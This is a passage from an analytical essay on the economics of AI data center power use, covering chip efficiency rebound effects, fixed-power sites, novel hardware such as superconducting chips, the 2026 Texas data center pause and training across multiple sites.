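The 2026 model does include buildings. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts operating costs at $0.9 billion a year. Spreading the $38 billion up-front investment over the life of the equipment brings the total to $8.5 billion a year. Electricity accounts for about $0.59 billion of this, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and average use of 71% of capacity. The investment bank Bernstein estimates $1.3 billion for electricity, as quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, but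 it assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At Epoch AI's price and average use, the two electricity estimates agree.

Server lifetime matters more than the electricity price. If the servers last three years, the total rises to about $13 billion a year and energy's share falls to 4.5%. If they last seven years, the total is about $7 billion a year and energy's share is about 8%.

Electricity is therefore a small cost, but efficient chips also reduce spending on substations, backup generators and cooling equipment, which developers buy by the megawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $14 billion for things other than computing hardware.

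### A ten-gigawatt example

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites. The run would use about 51,000 NVIDIA racks of 72 GPUs each. The racks would cost roughly $150 billion, and construction another $90 billion.

Ignoring interest, the yearly cost is $48.8 billion if the servers last four years, the buildings last fifteen, and the sites draw full power all year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table compares this with the cost using chips that are ten times more energy-efficient at the same price per unit of speed, and using chips that are ten times cheaper but no more energy-efficient. Building costs fall in proportion to power.

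| | Current chips | 10× more efficient | 10× cheaper | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, $bn a year | 37.5 | 37.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Buildings, $bn a year | 6.0 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Electricity, $bn a year | 5.3 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Total for the same compute, $bn a year | 48.8 | 38.6 | 15.0 | 4.9 |
| Compute on the original budget | 1× | 1.26× | 3.2× | 10× |
| Power on the original budget | 10 GW | 1.3 GW | 32 GW | 10 GW |

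Efficient chips cut the cost of the computation by only 21%. A developer that keeps its budget the same can buy 26% more compute, and its power use still falls by 87%. To get back to 10 GW, it would have to buy ten times as much compute in response to the lower cost, which implies a price elasticity of about 9.9 and spending of $386 billion a year.

Such a strong response is hard to believe. In the earlier model, where a training run is worth A·C^a, the elasticity is 1/(1−a), so *a* would have to be about 0.9, meaning that a run with ten times the compute would be worth almost eight times as much. The estimated elasticity of demand for tokens was close to 1, although it measures something different.

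Cheaper chips raise power use at any elasticity above zero, because each operation still needs as much energy as before. The threshold of 1 between saving and backfire applies here to spending, not power. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, the developer would spend 45% less but use 80% more power.

Cheaper chips can also cut costs much further than lower energy use can. Free chips would reduce the original cost by 77%, enough for the same budget to run 43 GW, while free electricity and buildings would reduce it by only 23%.

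If chips become ten times cheaper per unit of compute and ten times more energy-efficient, their cost per watt stays the same, and the original budget buys ten times the compute on the same 10 GW. GPUs have roughly followed this pattern, with an almost flat cost per watt. On a fixed budget, the footprint shrinks only if the energy used per computation falls faster than the cost per computation.

If energy efficiency rose a thousandfold and chip prices didn't change, the developer's $48.8 billion a year would pay for a site of only about 13 MW. The rebound argument therefore does not hold for every kind of efficient hardware.

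### How much do the assumptions matter?

The four-year and fifteen-year lifetimes and the electricity price are only illustrative. Changing them alters the size of the effects but not their direction:

| Assumption | Cost saving from 10× efficiency | Elasticity needed to restore 10 GW | Power on same budget, 10× efficiency | Power on same budget, 10× cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 21% | 9.9 | 1.3 GW | 32 GW |
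| Electricity at 12 cents | 28% | 7.2 | 1.4 GW | 27 GW |
| Servers last six years | 28% | 7.0 | 1.4 GW | 26 GW |
| Interest included | 29% | 6.8 | 1.4 GW | 26 GW |
| Building costs don't fall with power | 10% | 23 | 1.1 GW | 32 GW |
| Epoch AI's 2026 cost shares | 36% | 5.2 | 1.6 GW | 22 GW |

The row with interest uses the annual rates in Epoch AI's model, which are 24% of the purchase price for servers and 13% for buildings. The last row is calculated as if every cost except servers fell in proportion to power. This exaggerates the saving, because networking and staff costs would not fall tenfold, but the required elasticity is still above 5.

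A more serious simplification is ignoring that sellers choose their prices. In the original example, a seller could charge up to 27% more for the efficient servers before the developer would be better off with the old ones. At that price, the seller would keep the whole saving, and the developer would run the original computation on 1 GW.

Prices can also fall without any technical progress. Cottier and colleagues estimated that Google's TPU v4, an AI chip made for its own use, cost about $2,200 to manufacture, while a GPU of similar performance would have sold for about $12,100. The TPU figure excludes research and development, but the gap suggests how far competition could push prices down. In the example, halving the price of servers would let the same budget run 16 GW. Price competition among chip makers could therefore enlarge the footprint even if energy efficiency did not improve.

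### When power or chips are scarce

A developer may be limited by money, by the wait for a grid connection, or by the wait for chips. The table shows how a tenfold gain would change the footprint in each case. It uses the original example for the case where money is short.

| Kind of gain | Money is short | Power is short | Chips are short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× less energy per operation, same speed and price per chip | Power down 87%, chips up 26%, floor area down | Power unchanged, chips up to 10×, more indoor space but a similar site area | Power down 90%, chips unchanged, floor area down |
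| 10× cheaper chips, same speed and energy use | Power, chips and floor area up about 3.2× | All unchanged | All unchanged until factories make more |
| 10× faster chips, same power and price per chip | All unchanged, compute up 10× | All unchanged, compute up 10× | All unchanged, compute up 10× |

The floor-area entries are the least certain, but total site area probably follows power more closely than the number of chips. OpenAI's Abilene site covers 3.5 square kilometers, according to Epoch AI. Its planned 1.2 GW could power about 6,100 of the racks in the ten-gigawatt example. At about half a square meter each, those racks would cover less than a thousandth of the land. Aisles, cooling equipment, substations and open ground take up the rest.

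The constraint can also change from power to money as the developer expands. Filling 10 GW with the efficient chips would take about $1.5 trillion worth of servers, so a developer that had been short of power would probably run out of money first and leave some of its power capacity unused.

People close to the industry disagree about which input is scarcest. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta (2026) call electric power the most significant bottleneck, ahead of the supply of AI chips. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data center in the US more than $500 million over its life. At Epoch AI's prices, that would pay for about eight years of the data center's electricity. Developers who are waiting for power should therefore care much more about how soon they get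 it than about its price.

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Companies that can pay for the chips can usually also pay for gas turbines or other expensive sources of electricity. In the ten-gigawatt example, tripling the electricity price would raise the total cost by only 22%. This shows that developers can afford expensive power, but they may still have to wait for the equipment to generate it.

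In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Memory has risen from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63%. If that share stays so high, better processors alone can't make the whole chip ten times cheaper.

### Chip claims and facility claims

Developers of new hardware usually advertise energy efficiency, which would put their products in the top row of the table. But many of their efficiency figures cover a single chip or circuit, and a site's power needs also depend on memory, networking and cooling.

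By Epoch AI's figures, the other computing equipment in a current data center uses about 0.74 watts for every watt its GPUs use, and cooling and power losses rise with the total. If only the GPUs became ten times more efficient, the facility would become 2.1 times more efficient. Even GPUs that used no energy would make it only 2.3 times more efficient. In the ten-gigawatt example, a tenfold gain limited to the GPUs would reduce power on the original budget to 5.5 GW, compared with 1.3 GW if the gain applied to everything.

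NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin platform does ten times as much work per watt as its predecessor, Blackwell, according to S&P Global, but the power needed for training may fall by much less. The company also says Rubin can train mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network, on a quarter as many GPUs. However, each Rubin GPU draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, roughly twice as much as a Blackwell GPU. If training takes equally long, the GPUs would therefore need about half as much power.

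### Superconducting chips

Some of the most specific energy claims for alternatives to GPUs are about superconducting chips. These replace transistors with Josephson junctions, tiny switches made from materials that conduct electricity without resistance at very low temperatures. Johnson (2026) compares circuits that add two 4-bit numbers and finds that the superconducting version uses about 100,000 times less energy than a modern transistor version, or about 100 times less once cooling is included. The same presentation gives clock speeds above 100 gigahertz, but the fastest circuits and the ones that use the least energy belong to different superconducting families, so a single chip may not achieve both.

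Cooling uses so much energy because the chips run at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Thermodynamics sets a minimum of about 70 watts of refrigeration for each watt of heat removed at that temperature. *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware* (2021) reports just under 400 watts for the best systems and about 1,000 for the smaller ones in most laboratories. A small facility might therefore need more than twice as much cooling energy per operation as a large one. Cooling efficiency would then favor large sites, unlike the efficiency of the chips themselves.

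Refrigeration can cancel the energy advantage of superconducting circuits. *Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026) describes a superconducting circuit that imitates brain cells and performs 93,184 billion operations per second per watt, excluding cooling. That is over 140 times the figure for Tianjic, a conventional brain-inspired chip from 2020. With 300 watts of refrigeration per watt of heat, the superconducting circuit's figure drops to 311 billion, below Tianjic's 474 billion with ordinary cooling. The paper describes the factor of 300 as deliberately exaggerated, but it is close to what the best refrigerators achieve. A more efficient circuit design in the same paper would reach 8,962 billion after cooling. None of these operations is equivalent to the arithmetic used to train language models.

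*The need for sustainable hardware*, from the Belgian research center imec, estimates that a stack of 100 circuit boards, about the size of a shoebox, would perform 20 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit FLOP/s, equal to the peak speed of about 20,000 H100s. The stack would use 1 kilowatt at low temperature, or 500 kilowatts including refrigeration. At 40% utilization, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 145 days. Nobody has built the system, and its refrigeration plant would be much larger than the stack.

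imec advertises more than 100 trillion operations per second per watt, but its 16-bit speed divided by 500 kilowatts gives only 40 trillion. The higher figure appears to count 8-bit operations and a technique that skips zeros. At equal precision, the stack would be about 29 times as efficient as the NVIDIA racks in the ten-gigawatt example, before adding those racks' own cooling.

Snowcap Compute, a startup, similarly claims about 25 times the performance per watt of the best current chips, with cooling included, according to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025). This only weakly supports imec's estimate, because two of Snowcap's founding scientists previously worked on superconducting chips at imec. eeNews Europe reports that the company planned to produce test chips with customers at the end of 2026. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for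 Superconducting Digital Systems* (2024) covers processors, memory and packaging for training language models, but it is also a mathematical projection.

If the whole facility became 25 times more efficient and hardware prices didn't change, the budget in the ten-gigawatt example would pay for a facility of about 0.5 GW, which is still a very large data center. For the site to stay at 10 GW on the same budget, the hardware would also have to become 25 times cheaper per unit of speed. Snowcap's chief executive, Michael Lafferty, doesn't expect to sell the chips mainly on electricity savings. "Power (efficiency) is nice, but performance sells," he told reporters.

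### Reversible, photonic, analog and thermodynamic hardware

Ordinary logic circuits turn energy into heat with every operation. Reversible circuits preserve the information they work on and recover much of the energy, but they have to switch slowly. In an idealized version, halving the speed halves the energy per operation. The developer then needs twice as many chips for the same compute, and at current prices the extra chips cost more than the energy they save. In the ten-gigawatt example, power falls to 5 GW but the yearly cost rises from $48.8 billion to about $81 billion. Reversible hardware would make sense mainly where power is very scarce or chips are very cheap.

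Developers also have no urgent need for it. Ho and Erdil of Epoch AI estimate that if yearly energy costs were the only limit, conventional chips could support training runs of up to about 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly ten billion times the training compute of GPT-4.

Photonic processors use light to multiply numbers. Analog in-memory chips store a model's parameters in the cells that do the multiplication, which saves the energy of moving them. Engineers have built prototypes of both that run small trained networks. Training is harder because it makes many tiny adjustments to the parameters, which imprecise hardware can lose. Efficiency figures for these chips often cover only the part that multiplies and leave out the circuits that convert signals to and from digital form. A photonic processor would still need conventional memory, the largest component cost of current AI chips.

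Thermodynamic hardware uses random electrical noise to draw samples from probability distributions, a task that takes a digital chip many operations. So far it consists of small prototypes and simulations. Its energy savings are hard to express in FLOP per joule because it mostly performs a different kind of computation. Developers would also have to change how they train models to benefit from it.

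| Hardware | Main claim | Stage | What the claim usually covers | Place among the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | Less energy, higher speed | Small circuits; whole systems only on paper | Circuits or processors, often with refrigeration | Less energy per operation; faster chips if the price is low enough |
| Reversible | Less energy | Small circuits | Logic only | Less energy per operation, but more chips |
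| Photonic | Less energy, higher speed | Prototypes running trained networks | The multiplying core or the chip | Less energy per operation; possibly faster chips |
| Analog in-memory | Less energy for moving data | Prototypes running trained networks | The memory array or the chip | Less energy per operation |
| Thermodynamic | Less energy for random sampling | Small prototypes and simulations | The sampling circuit | Less energy, for suitable methods only |

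The last column is provisional because the energy claims don't include a reliable price for a complete training system. A superconducting computer that used a hundredth of a GPU cluster's energy for the same computation would shrink the largest sites if it cost the same per unit of speed. If it cost a hundredth as much, the sites' power use would stay the same. Early versions are likely to be expensive, as early transistors were, because they will be made in small numbers, so the first large sites built with them could draw less power than the GPU sites they replace.

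## What happens to an efficiency gain at a site with a fixed power supply?

More efficient chips may not reduce power use at a data center that can't get more electricity, because the operator can keep drawing the same number of megawatts and do more computation with them. If energy use stays the same, the rebound is 100%. It can't go higher, because the site has no more power to use, but it can be lower if the operator runs short of money or chips.

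### Why a site's megawatts change slowly

A data center can draw only as much power as the most limited part of its supply allows. A site on the grid needs power plants with spare output, transmission lines, substation transformers to lower the voltage, and a utility contract for a set capacity. A site that makes its own electricity needs gas turbines, fuel, and air-pollution permits.

Expanding any of these can take years. The wait for large transformers has grown from months to years, according to law firm Foley & Lardner's guide *The Great Power Up*, and gas turbines are even harder to get. Around 2024, the US think tank IFP described ten-year delays in permitting new transmission lines and connecting power plants to the grid. Sites with a connection also fill up slowly. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026) describes 17 large Texas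 projects, mostly data centers, that needed only final approval to switch on but would take about five years to reach their combined peak of 6.6 GW.

Developers also lose money if they give up reserved capacity. Under draft Texas rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a project of 75 MW or more that withdrew would get back only 20% of what remained of its per-megawatt deposit. A developer that withdrew because more efficient chips had made the site unnecessary would lose the rest.

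### Five years at the same draw

Rearranging the identity for facility power gives a site's computing speed:

peak FLOP/s = facility power × peak FLOP per joule / PUE

With power and PUE fixed, a site's computing speed grows as fast as its hardware's energy efficiency. At the 1.4-fold yearly gain that Epoch AI reports for leading GPUs, the site would be about 5.4 times as fast after five years. The 30 MW site in the earlier example, which needed ten million seconds for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, could then do 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time on the same power. Lowering its PUE from 1.2 to 1.1 would add a one-time gain of another 9%.

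This assumes that the operator replaces every chip in the fifth year. An operator that replaces equipment using a fifth of the site's power each year gains less, because some of the chips are always old:

| Efficiency growth per year | Computing speed after five years, all chips new | Computing speed after five years, a fifth replaced each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26× (broader set of GPUs) | 3.2× | 2.1× |
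| 1.4× (leading GPUs) | 5.4× | 3.1× |
| 2× (hypothetical) | 32× | 12× |

Even the full 5.4-fold gain would leave the site far behind the frontier. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fourfold a year, or roughly a thousandfold in five years. If a site could just host the largest run of its day, then five years later, even with the upgrade, it could complete only about 1/190 of the new largest run in the same time. At past rates of progress, developers who want to stay at the frontier need new sites as well as new chips.

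### Why operators care about computation per watt

In Epoch AI's model, a 1 GW data center costs $8.5 billion a year, including about $5.1 billion for servers and $0.59 billion for electricity. Suppose its computing sells for $10 billion a year, and new chips are twice as energy-efficient at the same price per unit of speed. If the operator does the same computation on half the power, it saves about $0.3 billion a year. If it fills the site with the new chips, it sells twice as much computing and spends another $5.1 billion a year on servers, which adds about $4.9 billion to its annual profit, less the cost of extra networking.

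Filling the site remains the better choice until the price of computing falls by almost half, which could happen if many operators expand at once. Still, the comparison explains why an operator with a fixed power supply would pay far more for efficient chips than the electricity savings alone could justify.

Consistent with this reasoning, NVIDIA advertises work per watt, and Meta's engineers have complained that power is scarce. Anthropic has told policymakers that the US AI industry will need at least 50 GW by 2028 and that supplying it will be a significant challenge. All three companies have an interest in these claims, since NVIDIA sells the replacement chips and the other two want more power for their models.

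Rated efficiency can mislead an operator just as rated speed can. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that peak speed matters less in AI training than sustaining steady output without wasting power while waiting for memory or the network.

### Refilling a site

In 2012, Oak Ridge National Laboratory upgraded its Jaguar supercomputer, keeping the 200 cabinets but replacing the boards inside and adding GPUs, and renamed it Titan. Speed on the Top500 test rose tenfold, while power rose only from about 7 to 8.2 MW.

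AI data centers are harder to refill because new racks need much more power than old ones. A hall that supplied 30 MW to 3,000 ordinary racks would have enough power for fewer than 300 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. Racks this dense are hard to cool with air alone, so operators usually use liquid. Ostrovsky describes how the coolant flows through metal plates that absorb the chips' heat, then transfers the heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. An operator converting an older hall has to shut it down to install the pipes, pumps and heavier power cables. A three-month shutdown would reduce the hall's output over five years by 5%.

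The old chips still work when the operator removes them, so it can sell them or move them to a site with spare power. If they keep running elsewhere, the total footprint grows, because the refilled site still draws as much power as before.

Refilling an old site with new chips also competes with building a new site. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of a site at $44 billion per gigawatt, including about $30 billion for computing hardware. Suppose those prices hold, new chips are g times as efficient as the old ones, and one unit is the computing that a gigawatt of old chips provides. A new gigawatt site then adds g units for $44 billion, while refilling an old site of the same size adds g − 1 units for $30 billion, because the new chips replace one unit of old computing. Refilling is cheaper per unit added only when g is above about 3.1, which takes 3.4 years if efficiency grows 1.4-fold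 a year. A good resale price for the old chips would shorten that time.

A developer that can get new power should therefore leave its existing chips running for several years and build elsewhere. Scarce power makes existing sites more valuable, and a developer that can't get new power has reason to replace its chips sooner.

### When the freed power stays unused

People who expect efficiency gains to be absorbed at fixed-power sites often forget that someone has to pay for the additional chips. Refilling costs the same as before only if cost efficiency improves as fast as energy efficiency. Otherwise, the cost of filling each megawatt rises by the ratio of the two. For a site with 1 GW of servers that originally cost $30 billion:

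| Gain in computation per joule | Gain in computation per dollar of hardware | Cost of refilling the site | Power used if the operator spends $30 billion again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4× | 5.4× | $30 billion | 1,000 MW |
| 5.4× | 2× | $81 billion | 370 MW |
| 5.4× | none | $161 billion | 190 MW |
| 1,000× | 100× | $300 billion | 100 MW |

GPUs have roughly followed the first row, so refilling a site has not required a larger budget. The last row describes hardware that is radically better and much cheaper. An operator that spent the original $30 billion on it would have a hundred times as much computing as before but would use only a tenth of the site's power.

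A shortage of chips can also delay refilling, even when the operator has the money. IFP wrote that limited production of memory and advanced chip packaging was holding back the global supply of AI chips. Memory's growing share of chip costs suggests that it is still scarce, but doesn't show how many chips the shortage has prevented companies from making. As long as chips are scarce, operators have reason to keep old ones running wherever they have power.

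### Is power really the limit?

The effects of a fixed power supply matter less if developers can get as much power as they want. Epoch AI took roughly that view of power availability in its December 2025 newsletter on power as a bottleneck. Ostrovsky also expects companies that can afford the chips to find the power, and points to xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.

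Data centers could also use the grid's spare capacity. Power companies build for the few hours of highest demand, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, credits Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University with the estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 GW if the new users cut their demand for 0.25% of the year, or about 22 hours. A developer would lose very little computing by saving a training run and pausing it for those hours, compared with waiting years for a connection.

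Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already do this if it were easy. One reason they don't, according to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, is that the current system doesn't reward large users for cutting demand when power is scarce. Regulators also increasingly assume that AI sites can't reduce their demand, so they require grid upgrades as if every user drew full power at once.

Other analysts think power is the main constraint. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity supply limits US computing capacity more than anything else. IFP called power the main technological barrier specific to building in the United States, because the chip shortage affected every country. It cited forecasts that AI data centers worldwide might need over 130 GW of additional power by 2030, while US generation would grow by only 30 GW.

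Power generation can grow quickly in some places. In Texas, peak solar output on the main grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress. But so much solar power arrives at midday that the price of electricity at 1 p.m. is now only 39% of the price in the most expensive hour, down from 93% in 2020. A data center that runs around the clock still needs another source of power at night.

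The two sides agree more than their headlines suggest. Ostrovsky accepts that grid connections have held AI companies back, and IFP recommended on-site gas turbines as a way around the delays. They disagree mainly about how far money can solve the problem. A rich developer can outbid others for a turbine, but if factories can't make more turbines, someone else has to wait. Power may therefore be a minor obstacle for the few companies that train frontier models but a serious one for the industry as a whole.

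### The Texas pause

Texas became a test of whether money can buy power on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators and ERCOT, the operator of the state's main grid, not to connect new data centers until they had audited the projects. Large users had asked for 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026).

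That figure is a poor guide to how much power developers will actually need, because many of the requests may be speculative or duplicates, Utility Dive reports. The projects facing the audit accounted for a smaller total of 200 GW, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026).

The order interrupted Batch Zero, a study of how much power the grid could allocate to each project of 75 MW or more. ERCOT continued some of the work and sent out provisional project classifications on 3 September, as Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) explains. But it had already said it would miss the study's deadline of 9 April 2027, and it had no new date.

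National Law Review noted that the order might not apply to data centers that generated all their own power. Abbott limited that option on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to pause its permits for data centers too. The agency handles the air-pollution permits that on-site gas plants need.

Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Later that month, the agency resumed reviewing permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* describes developers rushing to get approvals before Hinojosa takes office in January.

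However, the environmental permits are separate from grid connections. The audit that Abbott had made a condition of new connections was still unfinished on 3 December. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of projects had answered and that ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and present its findings a week later. Hinojosa has pledged a moratorium once she takes office.

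The pause is good evidence that the need for permission can limit how much power developers get, even when they have plenty of money. It is weaker evidence of a physical shortage, because Abbott's order also concerned water, public subsidies and effects on nearby communities. New York has also imposed a one-year ban on new data centers above 50 MW, according to Tom's Hardware. Restrictions like these make power at existing sites more valuable.

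### What outsiders can see

A site refilled with more efficient chips looks much the same from outside. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site with the same power draw needs about the same cooling. Its substation and backup generators can stay as they are. Satellite images may show construction during a refit, but they can't show how many operations the new chips perform.

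This also affects estimates of computing capacity that use a site's power and likely chips, as Epoch AI's usually do. If the operator replaced five-year-old chips without outsiders noticing, an estimate based on the old chips would be too low by a factor of about 5.4.

Official surveys can miss the change too. Abbott's list of required information covered financing, power, water, community impacts and ownership, but not chips or computing capacity. KEDT reported that ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual energy use, water use, noise levels and locations, and that only six had indicated by 3 December that they were open to it.

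Any rule that uses megawatts as a measure of computing therefore becomes less strict over time. If efficiency rises 1.4-fold a year for five years, a 75 MW site, the smallest that Batch Zero covers, could do as much computing as a 400 MW site can today.

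## Does training across several sites shrink the footprint or spread it?

A developer that can't get enough power at one site can train a single model across several. If fast dedicated links join the sites, the run needs about as much total power as it would at one site, so the footprint spreads out instead of shrinking. Linking sites also makes larger runs possible, because the power supply of one site no longer limits the run.

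### How several sites train one model

In each training step, the developer's computers process a batch of text and calculate the gradient, which has one number for each parameter that determines how to adjust that parameter.

The simplest way to divide this work is data parallelism. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model, receives a share of the batch proportional to its computing speed, and calculates a gradient from that share. The sites then exchange their gradients, average them, and apply the same average to their copies, so the copies are identical when the next batch begins.

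Apart from rounding, the average of the sites' gradients equals the gradient that one large site would have calculated from the whole batch, so splitting the training does not make the model worse. Training takes longer, however, because no site can finish its update until all the sites have exchanged gradients.

Developers also divide each copy of the model among many chips, but those chips have to communicate far more often. In a mixture-of-experts model, they exchange data at every layer. NVIDIA keeps this traffic inside a rack, where each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and sends the lighter gradient traffic over the slower network outside. Gradients are therefore the natural data to send between distant sites.

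Latency and bandwidth determine how long the exchange takes. Latency is the delay before a signal arrives, about 5 microseconds per kilometer of ordinary optical fiber. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, and developers can increase it by adding fiber.

Larger batches would let the sites communicate less often, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, the gradient is already accurate and extra text barely improves it. A run therefore needs a minimum number of updates, and the sites have to communicate at each one.

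### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

In October 2025, Epoch AI published a design for a 10 GW training run across 23 sites, the source of the earlier cost example, to test whether these limits rule out very large runs. The design puts data centers near gas power plants with spare capacity in the eastern United States and connects them with a 4,800 km ring of fiber. Over 100 days, they would train a model of 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4.

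| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 2,000 trillion tokens / 1.1 billion tokens per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time per batch | 100 days / 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Time allowed for each exchange | About 5% of the time per batch | Under 250 ms |
| Latency | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | 24 ms |
| Size of the gradient | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
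| Transmission time | 1.15 petabits / 6 petabits per second (Pbps) | About 190 ms |

Latency and transmission together take about 220 ms, which is within the limit. Even if the chips did nothing during the exchanges, the run would take at most five days longer. In practice, the sites could begin sending some parts of the gradient while still calculating others.

A 6 Pbps link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, an undersea cable across the Atlantic. But Epoch AI estimates the cost of the whole network at $410 million: $290 million for laying fiber and $120 million for switches. That is under 1% of the $90 billion cost of building the data centers.

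The estimate is probably too low because its itemized costs omit the transceivers that convert signals between electricity and light. The design has 7,500 channels on each of 23 links, with a transceiver at both ends of each channel, or 345,000 transceivers in all. At an illustrative $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion. The network would then cost more than nine times the estimate, but still less than 2% of the $240 billion for construction and computing hardware.

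The batch size matters much more than the price of the network. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from published research, while DeepSeek-V3's largest batches had 63 million. If 63 million were also the limit for the larger run, each batch would take 0.27 seconds, and 5% of that is 14 ms. Signals take 24 ms to travel around the ring, so the target could not be met at any bandwidth. The sites would have to be closer together, or the developer would have to accept a longer run.

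More efficient chips also make the network harder to build. Suppose new chips did ten times as much computation on the same 10 GW, and the developer used the gain to increase both the parameters and the training text about 3.2-fold. Epoch AI assumes that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of text. Each batch would then take about 2.7 seconds, and the gradient would be 3.2 times as large. The links would need about 33 Pbps, which would raise the cost of the network to about $1.1 billion at Epoch AI's prices. Developers could afford this, but bandwidth would have to keep growing as the runs grew. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, chip speeds are currently increasing faster than the speeds of the networks between them.

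### Why developers still prefer large campuses

Epoch AI expects companies to choose a single large campus whenever they can get enough power for it. Long links add points of failure, and the software has to schedule work and save progress across distant sites. The developer must also deal with many permitting authorities, find skilled workers in each place, and get permission to lay fiber across state lines.

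A single campus is also a safer investment than several distant sites, because any training method that works across distant sites also works on one campus. A future method might need far more communication than long links can carry, and a company with 23 separate sites couldn't use that method at full scale.

Electricity utilities, however, often prefer several smaller customers in different regions to one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. US grid-connection requests above 200 MW take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to build sites as large as they can, and to split training runs above 10 GW among sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

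### What developers have done so far

Google trained its first Gemini model across several sites. According to *Multicluster training*, a set of technical notes, each group of 4,096 chips held one copy of the model, and Google used data parallelism between the groups. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* adds that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. For Gemini 2.5, Google split the work among nearby buildings. Epoch AI suspects it used two to four buildings, which together drew perhaps 40 MW. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster.

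These runs are good evidence that data parallelism between buildings works for frontier models, but weaker evidence that it works over long distances. In May 2025, NVIDIA tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Microsoft has built a permanent network over a similar distance. Its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. TechInformed reports that the Atlanta site opened in October 2025 and that the network serves both OpenAI and Microsoft's own AI teams. Microsoft added over 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

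Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie said in 2025 that the company's network for linking AI data centers supports up to 400 terabits per second. That is a fifteenth of the capacity of one link in Epoch AI's 10 GW design. If Microsoft used its whole network for one training run, it could send the 16-bit gradient of a model with about 6 trillion parameters in a quarter of a second. The network could therefore support a very large model, but not the one in Epoch AI's design.

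Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure*, write that Google can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data center and more than a million across several. They are describing the network's capacity, not reporting a training run of that size. DriveNets (2026), a networking company, announced that it had joined two NVIDIA H200 clusters 52 miles apart. It called this the industry's first commercial deployment of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's announcement the year before.

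### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout.

Rollouts don't depend on one another, so separate sites can generate them without exchanging gradients. Rollouts are also much smaller than gradients. A rollout of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, whereas the 16-bit gradient of a model with 32 billion parameters is 64 gigabytes. The sites need new copies of the model from time to time, but they can keep working while the next copy arrives because the one they use can be two to five updates old.

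Prime Intellect used over 800 computers in different places to generate rollouts for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that generating the rollouts took four times as much compute as training, so about 80% of the compute needed no fast links. If reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of frontier training, more of the footprint could be in places unsuitable for pretraining.

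Developers may still choose to train at a single site. Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized facility. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that reinforcement learning was not yet well understood, so its effect on where training takes place was highly uncertain.

### Communicating less often with DiLoCo

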